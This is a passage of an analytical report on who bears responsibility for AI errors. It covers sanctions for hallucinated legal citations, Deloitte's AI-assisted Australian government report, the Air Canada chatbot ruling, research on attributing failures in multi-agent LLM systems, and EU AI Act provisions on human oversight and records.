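He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 in fees for his work on the problem and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs of nearly $25,000. He punished no individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies as sincere. He also threw out the briefs and refused Lacey's request for documents. He wrote that Lacey, who owed none of the money, was clearly not at fault, but he thought lawyers would take more care if citing false law could lose their clients a motion.

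### Later rulings and the number of cases

Courts in 2026 have continued to hold the signer responsible, and they have punished concealment more heavily than the original mistake. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, summarises several rulings. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and said a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said that earlier disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. The largest amount Vaquill found for a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. The court held that deleting invented cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up.

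Using a specialist product is not a defence. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris* had used CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. These products have since changed, but a signer would need newer evidence to assume that they no longer produce invented material. The library also reports that one US state's court rules now require filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

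Invented cases have also reached official decisions, as Wilner feared. The Paris law lecturer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists a Georgia case from May 2026 in which both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on faulty citations. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

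Charlotin's database is also the usual source for the number of such cases. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. The count leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed, so it can't show what share of filings contain invented cases, or whether that share is rising. Part of the growth in the count may come from judges checking more often.

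Many of the 2,184 decisions record only a warning, and 885 of the US entries concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. The annual number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by October.

In 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A court can decide who is responsible without identifying the model, because the duty lies with the person who signed the filing.

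### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to people with certain obligations under the welfare system. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

Deloitte used generative AI at two stages. With the department's agreement, it analysed the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that the department hosted. Shortly before delivering the report, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. Deloitte described these steps in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, and said that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

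Asking a model to complete a citation is riskier than asking it to format one, because the model may not have the missing details and can invent them. Deloitte had given the tools its full source list, so a person could have checked each finished citation against it.

The department had little time to find the errors itself. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on July 1, 2025, the proposed timetable gave it until the end of the next day to comment. The final report was dated July 4. The department also had no particular reason to look up the references, since it had hired Deloitte for independent expert advice and didn't know that AI had completed them.

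A welfare academic noticed the problem after publication and contacted a journalist. On August 22, the journalist sent the department a list of errors, which appears in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages, but she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. Deloitte gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a software design principle, although the journalist said it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

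On September 2, Deloitte informed the Department of Finance that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never told her department that AI had caused the errors. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked the firm to correct its statement to the Department of Finance, review the whole report, publish an explanation of the corrections and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.

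The corrected report of September 26 disclosed the use of AI for the first time. But according to Deloitte's covering letter, the disclosure concerned the approved tool for analysing code. The letter's list of changes includes no disclosure of ChatGPT or MyAssist, which had handled the citations. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude that the department's own tool had invented the references.

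Deloitte also corrected the court-case summary, so the errors were not limited to references. It said none of the changes affected its findings, which may be true of the findings about the code. After the September corrections, the department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page.

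The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) pointed out that the refund was less than a quarter of the contract price. Deloitte kept about A$342,000. In its chief executive's letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". This is hard to reconcile with its September letter, in which the firm said the output had been reviewed in line with its training and policies.

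The government then changed its contracts with consultants. The Department of Finance issued new work-order templates that bar suppliers from using AI systems without the agency's consent. With consent, a supplier may use only the systems the agency has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. Suppliers on the government's consultancy panels must also declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025*, and they remain responsible for their services whether or not they use AI.

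Deloitte's rules already required staff to review AI output and tell clients about it. The new terms put similar requirements in the contract, so an agency can enforce them. The records could also show which tool completed a particular citation, something Deloitte's letters never established.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot said Moffatt could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page that said the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt also phoned an employee, who said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply.

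Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on November 17, between the outward and return flights. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where tribunal member Christopher Rivers ruled in Moffatt's favour in February 2024.

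Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was, in his words, not the airline's, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

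Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's reply. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another, or know which part to believe. The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it but did not provide those terms.

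Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. By his own figures, the damages are $20 too low because he made two $10 errors. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which comes to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. Moffatt had correctly calculated a difference of $880.36 between the ticket prices and two $380 fares, and Rivers mistakenly corrected it to $870.36. He also made the reduced outward fare $10 too high when he added the charges and tax.

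The decision has limited legal weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. Air Canada also did not explain how its chatbot worked, so it may have been a scripted program rather than a language model. In the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) considers the ruling a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so it would also apply to a modern compound system that made the same promise.

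### Who noticed and who paid

| | Court brief | Consultancy report | Airline chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the error | The special master | A welfare academic | The customer, after speaking to employees |
| Who paid | Two law firms, US$31,100 | Deloitte, A$97,587 | Air Canada, C$812 |
| Who else bore a cost | Lacey, who lost her request for documents, and State Farm, which paid most of its own legal costs | The department, which paid about A$342,000 for a report it replaced twice | Moffatt, who waited 15 months for a ruling |
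| Source of the error | One of three AI tools, or a copying mistake | ChatGPT or MyAssist | Unknown |

In all three cases, someone outside the responsible business found the errors. Lacey's lawyers and Deloitte could have found their own errors earlier, but they either left the checking to someone else or did it badly.

The disputes leave open whether a developer can be liable, because nobody brought a claim against one. Whether a business could recover its losses from its supplier would depend on their contract and the applicable liability law, but the injured party can claim from the business without waiting for that to be settled. Moffatt could claim from Air Canada without knowing who had built the chatbot, which would have been almost impossible for a customer to find out.

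### Whether paying for errors leads to checking

A business has a financial reason to check only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer who charges $500 an hour needs ten minutes to verify each of 27 citations. The full check takes four and a half hours and costs $2,250. If the penalty is $31,100, the check is worth the cost when the chance of being penalised for skipping it is more than 7%. If the penalty is $3,000, Vaquill's median for US lawyer cases with a dollar figure, the chance would have to exceed 75%.

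Lawyers also risk suspension, embarrassment and the loss of clients, which probably matter more to most of them than $3,000. Yet several years of publicity and sanctions have not stopped the cases. These risks may have made individual lawyers more careful while AI use grew fast enough to raise the total number of cases, but Charlotin's count cannot separate the two effects.

The incentive is weaker for an airline, because each customer loses little and few will spend 15 months on a claim. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose $650 each, and ten of them win awards like Moffatt's. The customers lose $650,000 in total, while the airline pays about $8,000. The airline would save money by leaving the chatbot uncorrected unless bad publicity or a regulator added to the cost. Deloitte refunded much more, but it kept more than three-quarters of its fee for a report it admitted was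 below standard.

Holding someone responsible also works better when they can find the error. Lacey's lawyers could have found the invented cases with a few searches, as Wilner did. Deloitte's staff could have looked up Crawford's books in a library catalogue. Neither group needed to know which model had written the citations, because a citation is equally easy to check whatever its source. Knowing that AI was involved, however, would probably have made the K&L Gates lawyers more suspicious.

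Air Canada could have asked its chatbot common questions about refunds and compared the answers with its policy. If the chatbot was a language model, its answers would have varied, so the airline would have needed to keep testing it and sampling real conversations, just as the shop in the refund example might sample last week's cases.

By Rivers's reasoning, that shop would also be responsible for its assistant's false promise of a refund, even if the error began when a gateway secretly substituted a weaker model. The shop could notice that the promise contradicted its policy, but it would struggle to prevent the next one without knowing which component had failed. A business in this position needs to negotiate the right to see its suppliers' records before anything goes wrong. Australia's new contract terms require such records from consultants, whereas Wilner's order and Rivers's ruling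 settled who should pay but did not identify the faulty component.

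## Tracing an error to the component that caused it

To prevent the next error, a business has to decide which part of its system to change. Making that decision requires a trace and a reliable way to read it.

### A quote with an outdated price

Suppose a hotel asks the online shop for a quote for 40 kettles. The shop raised the price from $60 to $66 on Monday, but nobody refreshed the copy of the price list that its assistant searches. The trace shows five steps:

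| Step | Component | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query model | Misspelled the kettle's name in the search query |
| 2 | Search step | Found the right kettle anyway, in last week's price list, at $60 |
| 3 | Drafting model | Wrote a quote for 40 × $60 = $2,400 |
| 4 | Checking model | Compared the quote with the price list from step 2 and passed it |
| 5 | Sales manager | Read the quote and signed it |

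The quote should have been for $2,640. The misspelling was the first mistake but harmless, because a correctly spelled query would have found the same old list. The search was the earliest step where a fix would have made the quote correct. The checking model should have caught the error, but it had only the old list to compare with, so it could confirm only that the drafting model had copied the price correctly. The manager could also have caught it, if she remembered the price rise.

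The shop can repair the search by refreshing the list every night, or repair the check by letting the checking model look up the live price. With a nightly refresh, an old price can still get through between refreshes. A live lookup would catch those prices, as well as old prices from other sources, such as an earlier email to the hotel.

No component reported a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) calls this a silent failure and notes that the usual remedy, repeating the call, doesn't help when the source is out of date. The search would return $60 again. In multi-agent systems, where several models with different roles pass work to one another, wrong runs often finish without any clear error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems. *Coordination as an Architectural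 Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline much like the shop's, in which later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

### Classifying failures with MAST

Most later work on tracing these failures starts from two studies from 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. For example, one agent may ignore another's input or fail to ask for clarification.

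The October 2025 version covers 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks. Human experts agreed closely on how to classify failures, with a kappa of 0.88, but that figure comes from only 15 traces. A language model labelled most of the traces. When the researchers tested OpenAI's o1 as an annotator, its agreement with the experts was 0.77. MAST's figures for how often each failure occurs therefore depend mainly on a model's labels, and would be too low for any failure the model tends to overlook.

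The hotel's quote would probably fall in MAST's third group, because the check was inadequate. Knowing the group helps a developer choose a safeguard, and Cemri and colleagues report that adding a check to one system improved its task success by 15.6%. But the classification doesn't identify the agent or step that caused the failure, so the shop still wouldn't know to check its price list.

### Finding the decisive error

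Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to identify both. They define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

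Several mistakes can meet this condition. In the quote, correcting any one of the search, the draft, the check or the manager's decision would have prevented the loss. The researchers choose the earliest mistake, which here is the one in the search.

The definition is ambiguous because it lets the actions after step t change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later step became correct, fixing the harmless misspelling would also correct the quote, and the query model would count as the cause of the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues presumably mean that later steps only respond to the correction, since they say that some mistakes don't cause the failure. The definition also identifies only an agent and a step, so it can't identify the underlying cause in the example, which was that nobody had refreshed the price list before the trace began.

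The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs on questions that require research or several tools. Of these, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled for a particular question, and they have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts divided the logs among themselves, discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and then checked one another's work. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. Sometimes they had to revisit a website to find out whether an agent had overlooked information or the site had never contained it.

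Each expert was uncertain about 15–30% of their own labels. The researchers don't give a kappa for the whole dataset, and their procedure would not have produced one, because only one person labelled each log in the first round. In a later study of other traces, *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators worked independently and all chose exactly the same point of failure in 74% of cases. At least two agreed in 96%. Their kappa on the main category of failure was 0.62, well below the 0.88 for MAST, although the two studies used different categories. Some of the cases where a model disagrees with the reference label may therefore be ones on which experts would also disagree.

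### How well models did in 2025

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows how often it named the right agent and the right step when it was not given the correct answer to the question, as would usually be the case in real use.

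| | Agent, short automatic systems | Step, short automatic systems | Agent, hand-designed system | Step, hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, every method found the right step less often than a random guess. The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are averages that include tests in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer. The two figures also come from different methods, because reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent and reading one step at a time was best for identifying the step. Combining the two methods raised step accuracy on the hand-designed system to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared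 with 17,000 for reading the whole log once.

Identifying the agent that caused an error is much easier than identifying the step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, one agent may act many times in a run, so a prediction can be wrong about the step but still right about the agent. If a web-browsing agent takes 25 of the 60 steps in a log, a developer who knows only that this agent caused the error still has 25 steps to read.

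The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. In the hand-designed system, all three correctly identified the web browser as the agent that most often made the decisive error. A shop with hundreds of bad quotes could count the diagnoses to decide which component to examine first, even if it couldn't trust any single diagnosis.

### Better results in 2026

One of the strongest results on Who&When since then comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They noticed that models diagnose long logs worse than short ones, so their method, DuoTrace, shortens the log first:

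1. Train a small network on successful runs so that it learns what normal steps look like.
2. In a failed run, measure how poorly the network reconstructs each step, and give extra weight to a step that looks much stranger than the one that called it.
3. Keep the strangest 20% of steps, along with the steps that called them and the steps they called.
4. Give this shorter log to a language model, which names the agent and the step.

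| Method | Agent, all logs | Step, all logs | Step, hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 with DuoTrace | 62.5% | 29.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 32.6% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with DuoTrace | 58.1% | 37.0% | 24.1% |
| CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% | 20.7% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

CORRECT, an earlier method, draws on a store of past errors. With DuoTrace, it found the right step in half of all logs, but on the hand-designed system it found only 18 of 58, while FAMAS found 24. FAMAS replays a task and looks for actions that tend to accompany failure, which takes more computing but provides evidence that isn't in the original log. Its six-case lead could be due to chance, and FAMAS did far worse on the short logs.

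The rise from 14.2% to 50.0% somewhat exaggerates the progress since 2025. Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the two kinds of system equal weight, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues weighted them by the number of logs. Weighted the same way as the later figure, the earlier one would be about 16%. Papers also differ in whether they give the model the correct answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, withholds it by default and counts only the first guess, but takes some comparison figures from papers with their own rules. Rankings across papers are therefore unreliable. Newer, stronger models than those in the DuoTrace table were available by autumn 2026 and might do better.

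In tests with a small Qwen model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions of where the error occurred in the hand-designed system were off by more than 30 steps. In *MAESTRO*, additional judge models disagreed about the cause of failure even when given the system's final response and the correct answer.

Suppose a developer needs 27 minutes for a full diagnosis, as the experts did, and five minutes to confirm or reject a suggested step. If half the suggestions are right, her average time falls to about 19 minutes. If 31% are right, it falls only to about 24 minutes, and whenever she confirms a wrong suggestion, she will try to repair a component that works.

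DuoTrace might also miss the kettle price. Its filter flags steps that differ from those in successful runs, and a search that returns $60 looks the same as it did the week before, when $60 was right.

### What a check between components adds

Catching an error before it spreads may be better than searching for it afterwards. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) measured how much checks that catch errors early contribute in Leni, an AI business analyst that companies use for spreadsheets and reports. Dastidar founded the company that makes Leni and is its chief executive, so the study is a vendor's evaluation of its own product.

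For spreadsheets, Leni uses what Dastidar calls a verification loop. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the file, and ordinary spreadsheet software recalculates every formula. A small specialist model then compares the results with the user's instructions. If it finds a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it and the specialist checks again. The table shows how the scores rose on 400 spreadsheet tasks and on GAIA, a set of research questions.

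| | Spreadsheet tasks | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.25% | About 60% |
| With prompts and surrounding software | 89.75% | About 70% |
| With a small model choosing a model for each step | Not tested separately | About 74% |
| With the verification loop | 91.25% | 75.2% |

Prompts and surrounding software added 9.5 percentage points on the spreadsheets, and the loop added 1.5. The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the files it checked contained an error. It flagged eight of these, a catch rate of 20%, and repaired six. With so few errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. The loop raised no false alarms on the 357 correct files, which makes it safe to use, because a loop does harm only when it breaks more correct results than it repairs incorrect ones.

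The 9.5 points are less certain than they look because the base model's score came from a public leaderboard, where the model ran with a three-line prompt, and Dastidar did not rerun it under Leni's conditions. The intermediate GAIA figures are internal estimates. Leni has published its run records, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment because its prompts, training data and specialist models are secret. Dastidar corrected an earlier company claim of 77.6% on GAIA, which had included the best of several attempts on some questions. The small figure for the loop is more believable because the company sells verification and would benefit from a larger one, but it also sells the surrounding software.

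The specialist seems to matter within the loop, because when Claude checked its own spreadsheets instead, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes this to the specialist's independence, but the specialist had also been trained for this job. Separating the two explanations would take a third test, with a general model from another company as the checker. The comparison also comes from single runs, so the difference of four tasks could be luck.

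Leni's loop would have approved the hotel's quote, because recalculation would confirm that 40 × 60 is 2,400 and nothing in the file would show that the price had changed. The company has also not yet sorted the 32 errors that the loop missed by whether the comparison, the recalculation or the reading of the task caused them. Most of a system's failures can therefore remain unexplained even when it keeps detailed records of its own checks.

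Once a system finds an error, it also has to respond in the right way. Suresh Babu and Agrawal built an orchestrator that first guesses the type of fault and then chooses a remedy, such as fetching fresh documents when the old ones are out of date. In 100 test tasks with planted faults, it completed 98.8%, while a system that simply tried again completed 94.5%. The gap was wider when each system had only one attempt at recovery, with completion rates of 94.0% and 85.3%. However, the researchers chose both the faults and the remedies, so real faults that fit none of their categories would be harder to repair.

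### Models that review their own work

Dastidar's comparison suggests that a model judges its own output poorly. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, found the opposite in a different task. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet to sort 1,881 messages from online maths tutors into eleven categories, such as giving a hint or praising a student. Each model then reviewed its own labels and those of the other two models.

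Without any review, the average kappa with the reference labels was 0.32. It rose to 0.64 when models reviewed their own labels, but only to 0.44 when they reviewed another model's. The researchers recommend self-review as the default and cross-review only for pairs of models that have done well in tests.

One reason to be careful with this result is that Gemini helped create the reference labels. A human coder and Gemini each labelled every message, and a second person settled the 501 disagreements without knowing which label was Gemini's. That person chose Gemini's label 53% of the time, so Gemini's original labels matched the final reference for about 88% of messages. Yet in the experiment, Gemini's unreviewed labels mostly showed moderate agreement at best with the same reference. Its labels must have changed a great deal between the two rounds, perhaps because of a different prompt.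 If the experiment's first pass was unusually poor, part of the gain from self-review may only have made up for that.

Some of the paper's results are also inconsistent. It reports average kappas after self-review of 0.77 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT, and says that all three models exceeded 0.60. But an overall average of 0.64 would require Claude's to be about 0.42. The paper also says in one place that Claude lowered agreement when it checked GPT's labels, and in another that it consistently improved agreement on some categories. A developer should therefore not use these results to choose a pair of models without running a new test.

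The two studies may disagree because their review tasks differed. A model that labels tutoring messages has the message and the category definitions, and a second look can correct a wrong label. In the spreadsheet tasks, the reviewer had to compare recalculated values with what the user wanted, and a model that had just written the formulas may have accepted them too readily. Differences in ability could also explain part of the result, since Claude 3 Sonnet was a much older model than GPT-5 and may have been a poor reviewer of its work. In the hotel example, neither kind of review would have helped without new evidence, because any model that saw only last week's price list could have reasonably approved $60.

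### Audits of the whole chain

Component tests can also miss failures that arise when components are combined. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors usually test either a model in isolation or a finished application from the outside. Testing the model alone leaves out the filters, instructions, databases and other software around it, while testing the application from the outside may reveal a bad result but not what caused it. They want auditors to also examine the cascade, which is how each component's output changes what the next ones do.

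They describe a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second company's classifier labels the messages together as a crisis. A language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the employee's passing complaint results in a formal report about them.

It is hard to say which step was wrong. The database found relevant messages, the classifier's caution may have been justified, and the language model responded to the crisis described in its input. Each component could pass its own test. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about accidents in which every component works as designed, and concludes that checks on components can't replace checks on the system. Searching for one decisive error, as in Who&When, may give a misleading answer in such a case, because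 the method has to attribute the failure to a single component.

Neumann and Singh use the chatbot as a hypothetical example to support an argument and a research agenda. They don't show how many real failures arise this way. Auditing combinations also takes a lot of work. A system with five components, each with three versions, has 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and an agent that chooses its own tools while it runs creates more. An auditor would have to concentrate on combinations that occur often or could do serious harm.

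A trace makes such an audit easier because the auditor can change one step and run the rest again. For the hotel's quote, she would replace the old price list with the current one. If the total became $2,640, she would have good evidence that the search step caused the error. Model outputs vary from run to run, though, so she would need repeated runs both with and without the change. Suppose a failed request succeeds 40% of the time when it is run again unchanged. One success after a correction would then be weak evidence, but 18 successes in 20 corrected runs, compared with 8 in 20 unchanged ones, would be convincing.

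### What a trace must record

Tracing an error takes more than a transcript of the agents' messages. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark for finding the responsible agent and step, worked from complete traces, including tool interactions. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's orchestrator also keeps the plan, the retrieved documents, the results of checks, and the history of retries and repairs. The table applies these ideas to the hotel's quote and adds some details needed only for a dispute or a rerun.

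| What to record | What it would show about the quote | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Each retrieved document, with its source and date | That the price list was a week old | The shop or its search supplier |
| The full input to each model call | Whether anyone told the drafting model to check dates | The shop, except for text the provider added |
| The model, version and settings used | Whether a different model wrote the draft, and how to rerun it | The provider or gateway |
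| Which step called which, including retries | Where else the old price went | Whoever runs the orchestrator |
| Each check's verdict and the evidence it used | That the checking model saw only the old list | The shop or its software vendor |
| What the manager saw, changed and approved | Whether the date was on her screen | The shop |

The document's date is the most important entry in this trace, and it would be easy to leave out. Without it, the trace would show a search that found the right product, a correct multiplication and two approvals.

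As in the kettle refund, typically no single organisation sees every component, and Neumann and Singh point out that each can control only its own. Open-weight models solve only part of this problem, because outsiders can inspect the model but not the software around it. At a minimum, the companies could label their records with a shared request number so that someone could later combine them. The companies' contracts would have to specify who may request the records and how quickly they must be supplied.

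The gaps grow if the hotel also uses an AI agent to negotiate with the shop's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, assume a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. New failures appear, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. The shop's trace could show that its agent sent the quote, but not why the hotel's agent accepted it.

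Each party also has reasons to keep its records private. The shop's records contain customers' messages and perhaps its profit margins. The provider's records could reveal how its safety filters work, which would help people evade them. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its search for the serving faults of 2025. The companies could limit what they share by disclosing only the records of a single disputed request, or by letting an independent auditor read them. A court may also be able to order disclosure, as the next section discusses, but a shop that needs to repair its assistant this week can't wait for a court order.

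The cost of tokens limits how many logs anyone can examine. At 17,000 tokens per log, the 2025 method that uses the fewest tokens would need 170 million to examine 10,000 requests, most of which would have nothing wrong with them. A shop would do better to read a random sample and the cases that customers complain about. Keeping full traces only for runs that reported an error would save storage, but it would have deleted the trace of the hotel's quote, since every step in it appeared to succeed.

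## European law on human oversight and liability

Three European Union laws affect who must check an AI system's output and who pays for its errors. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. The revised Product Liability Directive makes software companies liable for certain kinds of harm. These laws assign responsibility differently, so the same refused loan can have quite different legal consequences under each.

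### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €15,000 loan. A credit agency's model gives her a score of 41 out of 100. The bank's loan software, bought from a vendor, fetches the score and sends her bank statements to a language model made by another company. The language model's half-page summary lists a €9,000 car loan among her debts. She had paid off that loan in March, but the model treated the final payment as an ordinary instalment. A bank employee reads the score and the summary and clicks "Refuse".

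Four companies had a part in the refusal, and the applicant has dealt with only one of them. The employee could have found the mistake by opening the March statement.

### What the AI Act requires of the loan software

Most of the AI Act's duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The employee's click wouldn't change that classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under these guidelines, human involvement has no effect on the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, and the vendor might argue that a summary is preparation. But another law firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and assessing someone's finances from her bank statements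 is almost certainly profiling.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider here is the vendor. It has to deliver the software in a form that enables the employee to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
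- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The vendor can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the bank to carry out. It could link each debt in the summary to the matching line in the statements, so the employee could check the car loan with one click. It could also tell the bank how much time to allow for each file.

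These duties concern what the employee is able to do, and the Act qualifies them with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read and refuse each command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. An employee using loan software could have the same abilities and do equally poorly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when a reviewer understands a system's limits well enough, and that testing for compliance will be complex.

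A vendor could still measure part of it by planting errors in old loan files, as a company can with approval prompts. Article 14 doesn't require such a test, but without one, the vendor would have little evidence that its oversight measures work.

The EU AI Act requires more than one human reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer, like a second checking model, would help a loan applicant only if the second judgement was independent of the first.

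### The bank's duties and records

The bank is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who needs a manager's permission to overrule a low score, or whose bonus depends on how many files she closes, arguably lacks the authority or the support. The bank must also monitor the software. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

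Article 26 also requires the bank to tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk AI system in a decision about her. It doesn't require the bank to name the models or their suppliers, so she could not discover the mistaken car loan from this notice alone.

The rule on records is looser than the list of useful trace entries in the previous section. The European Commission's *Article 12* says a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. A vendor of loan software could argue that a log with the score, the summary and the employee's click is enough,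 even though it wouldn't show whether she had opened the statements.

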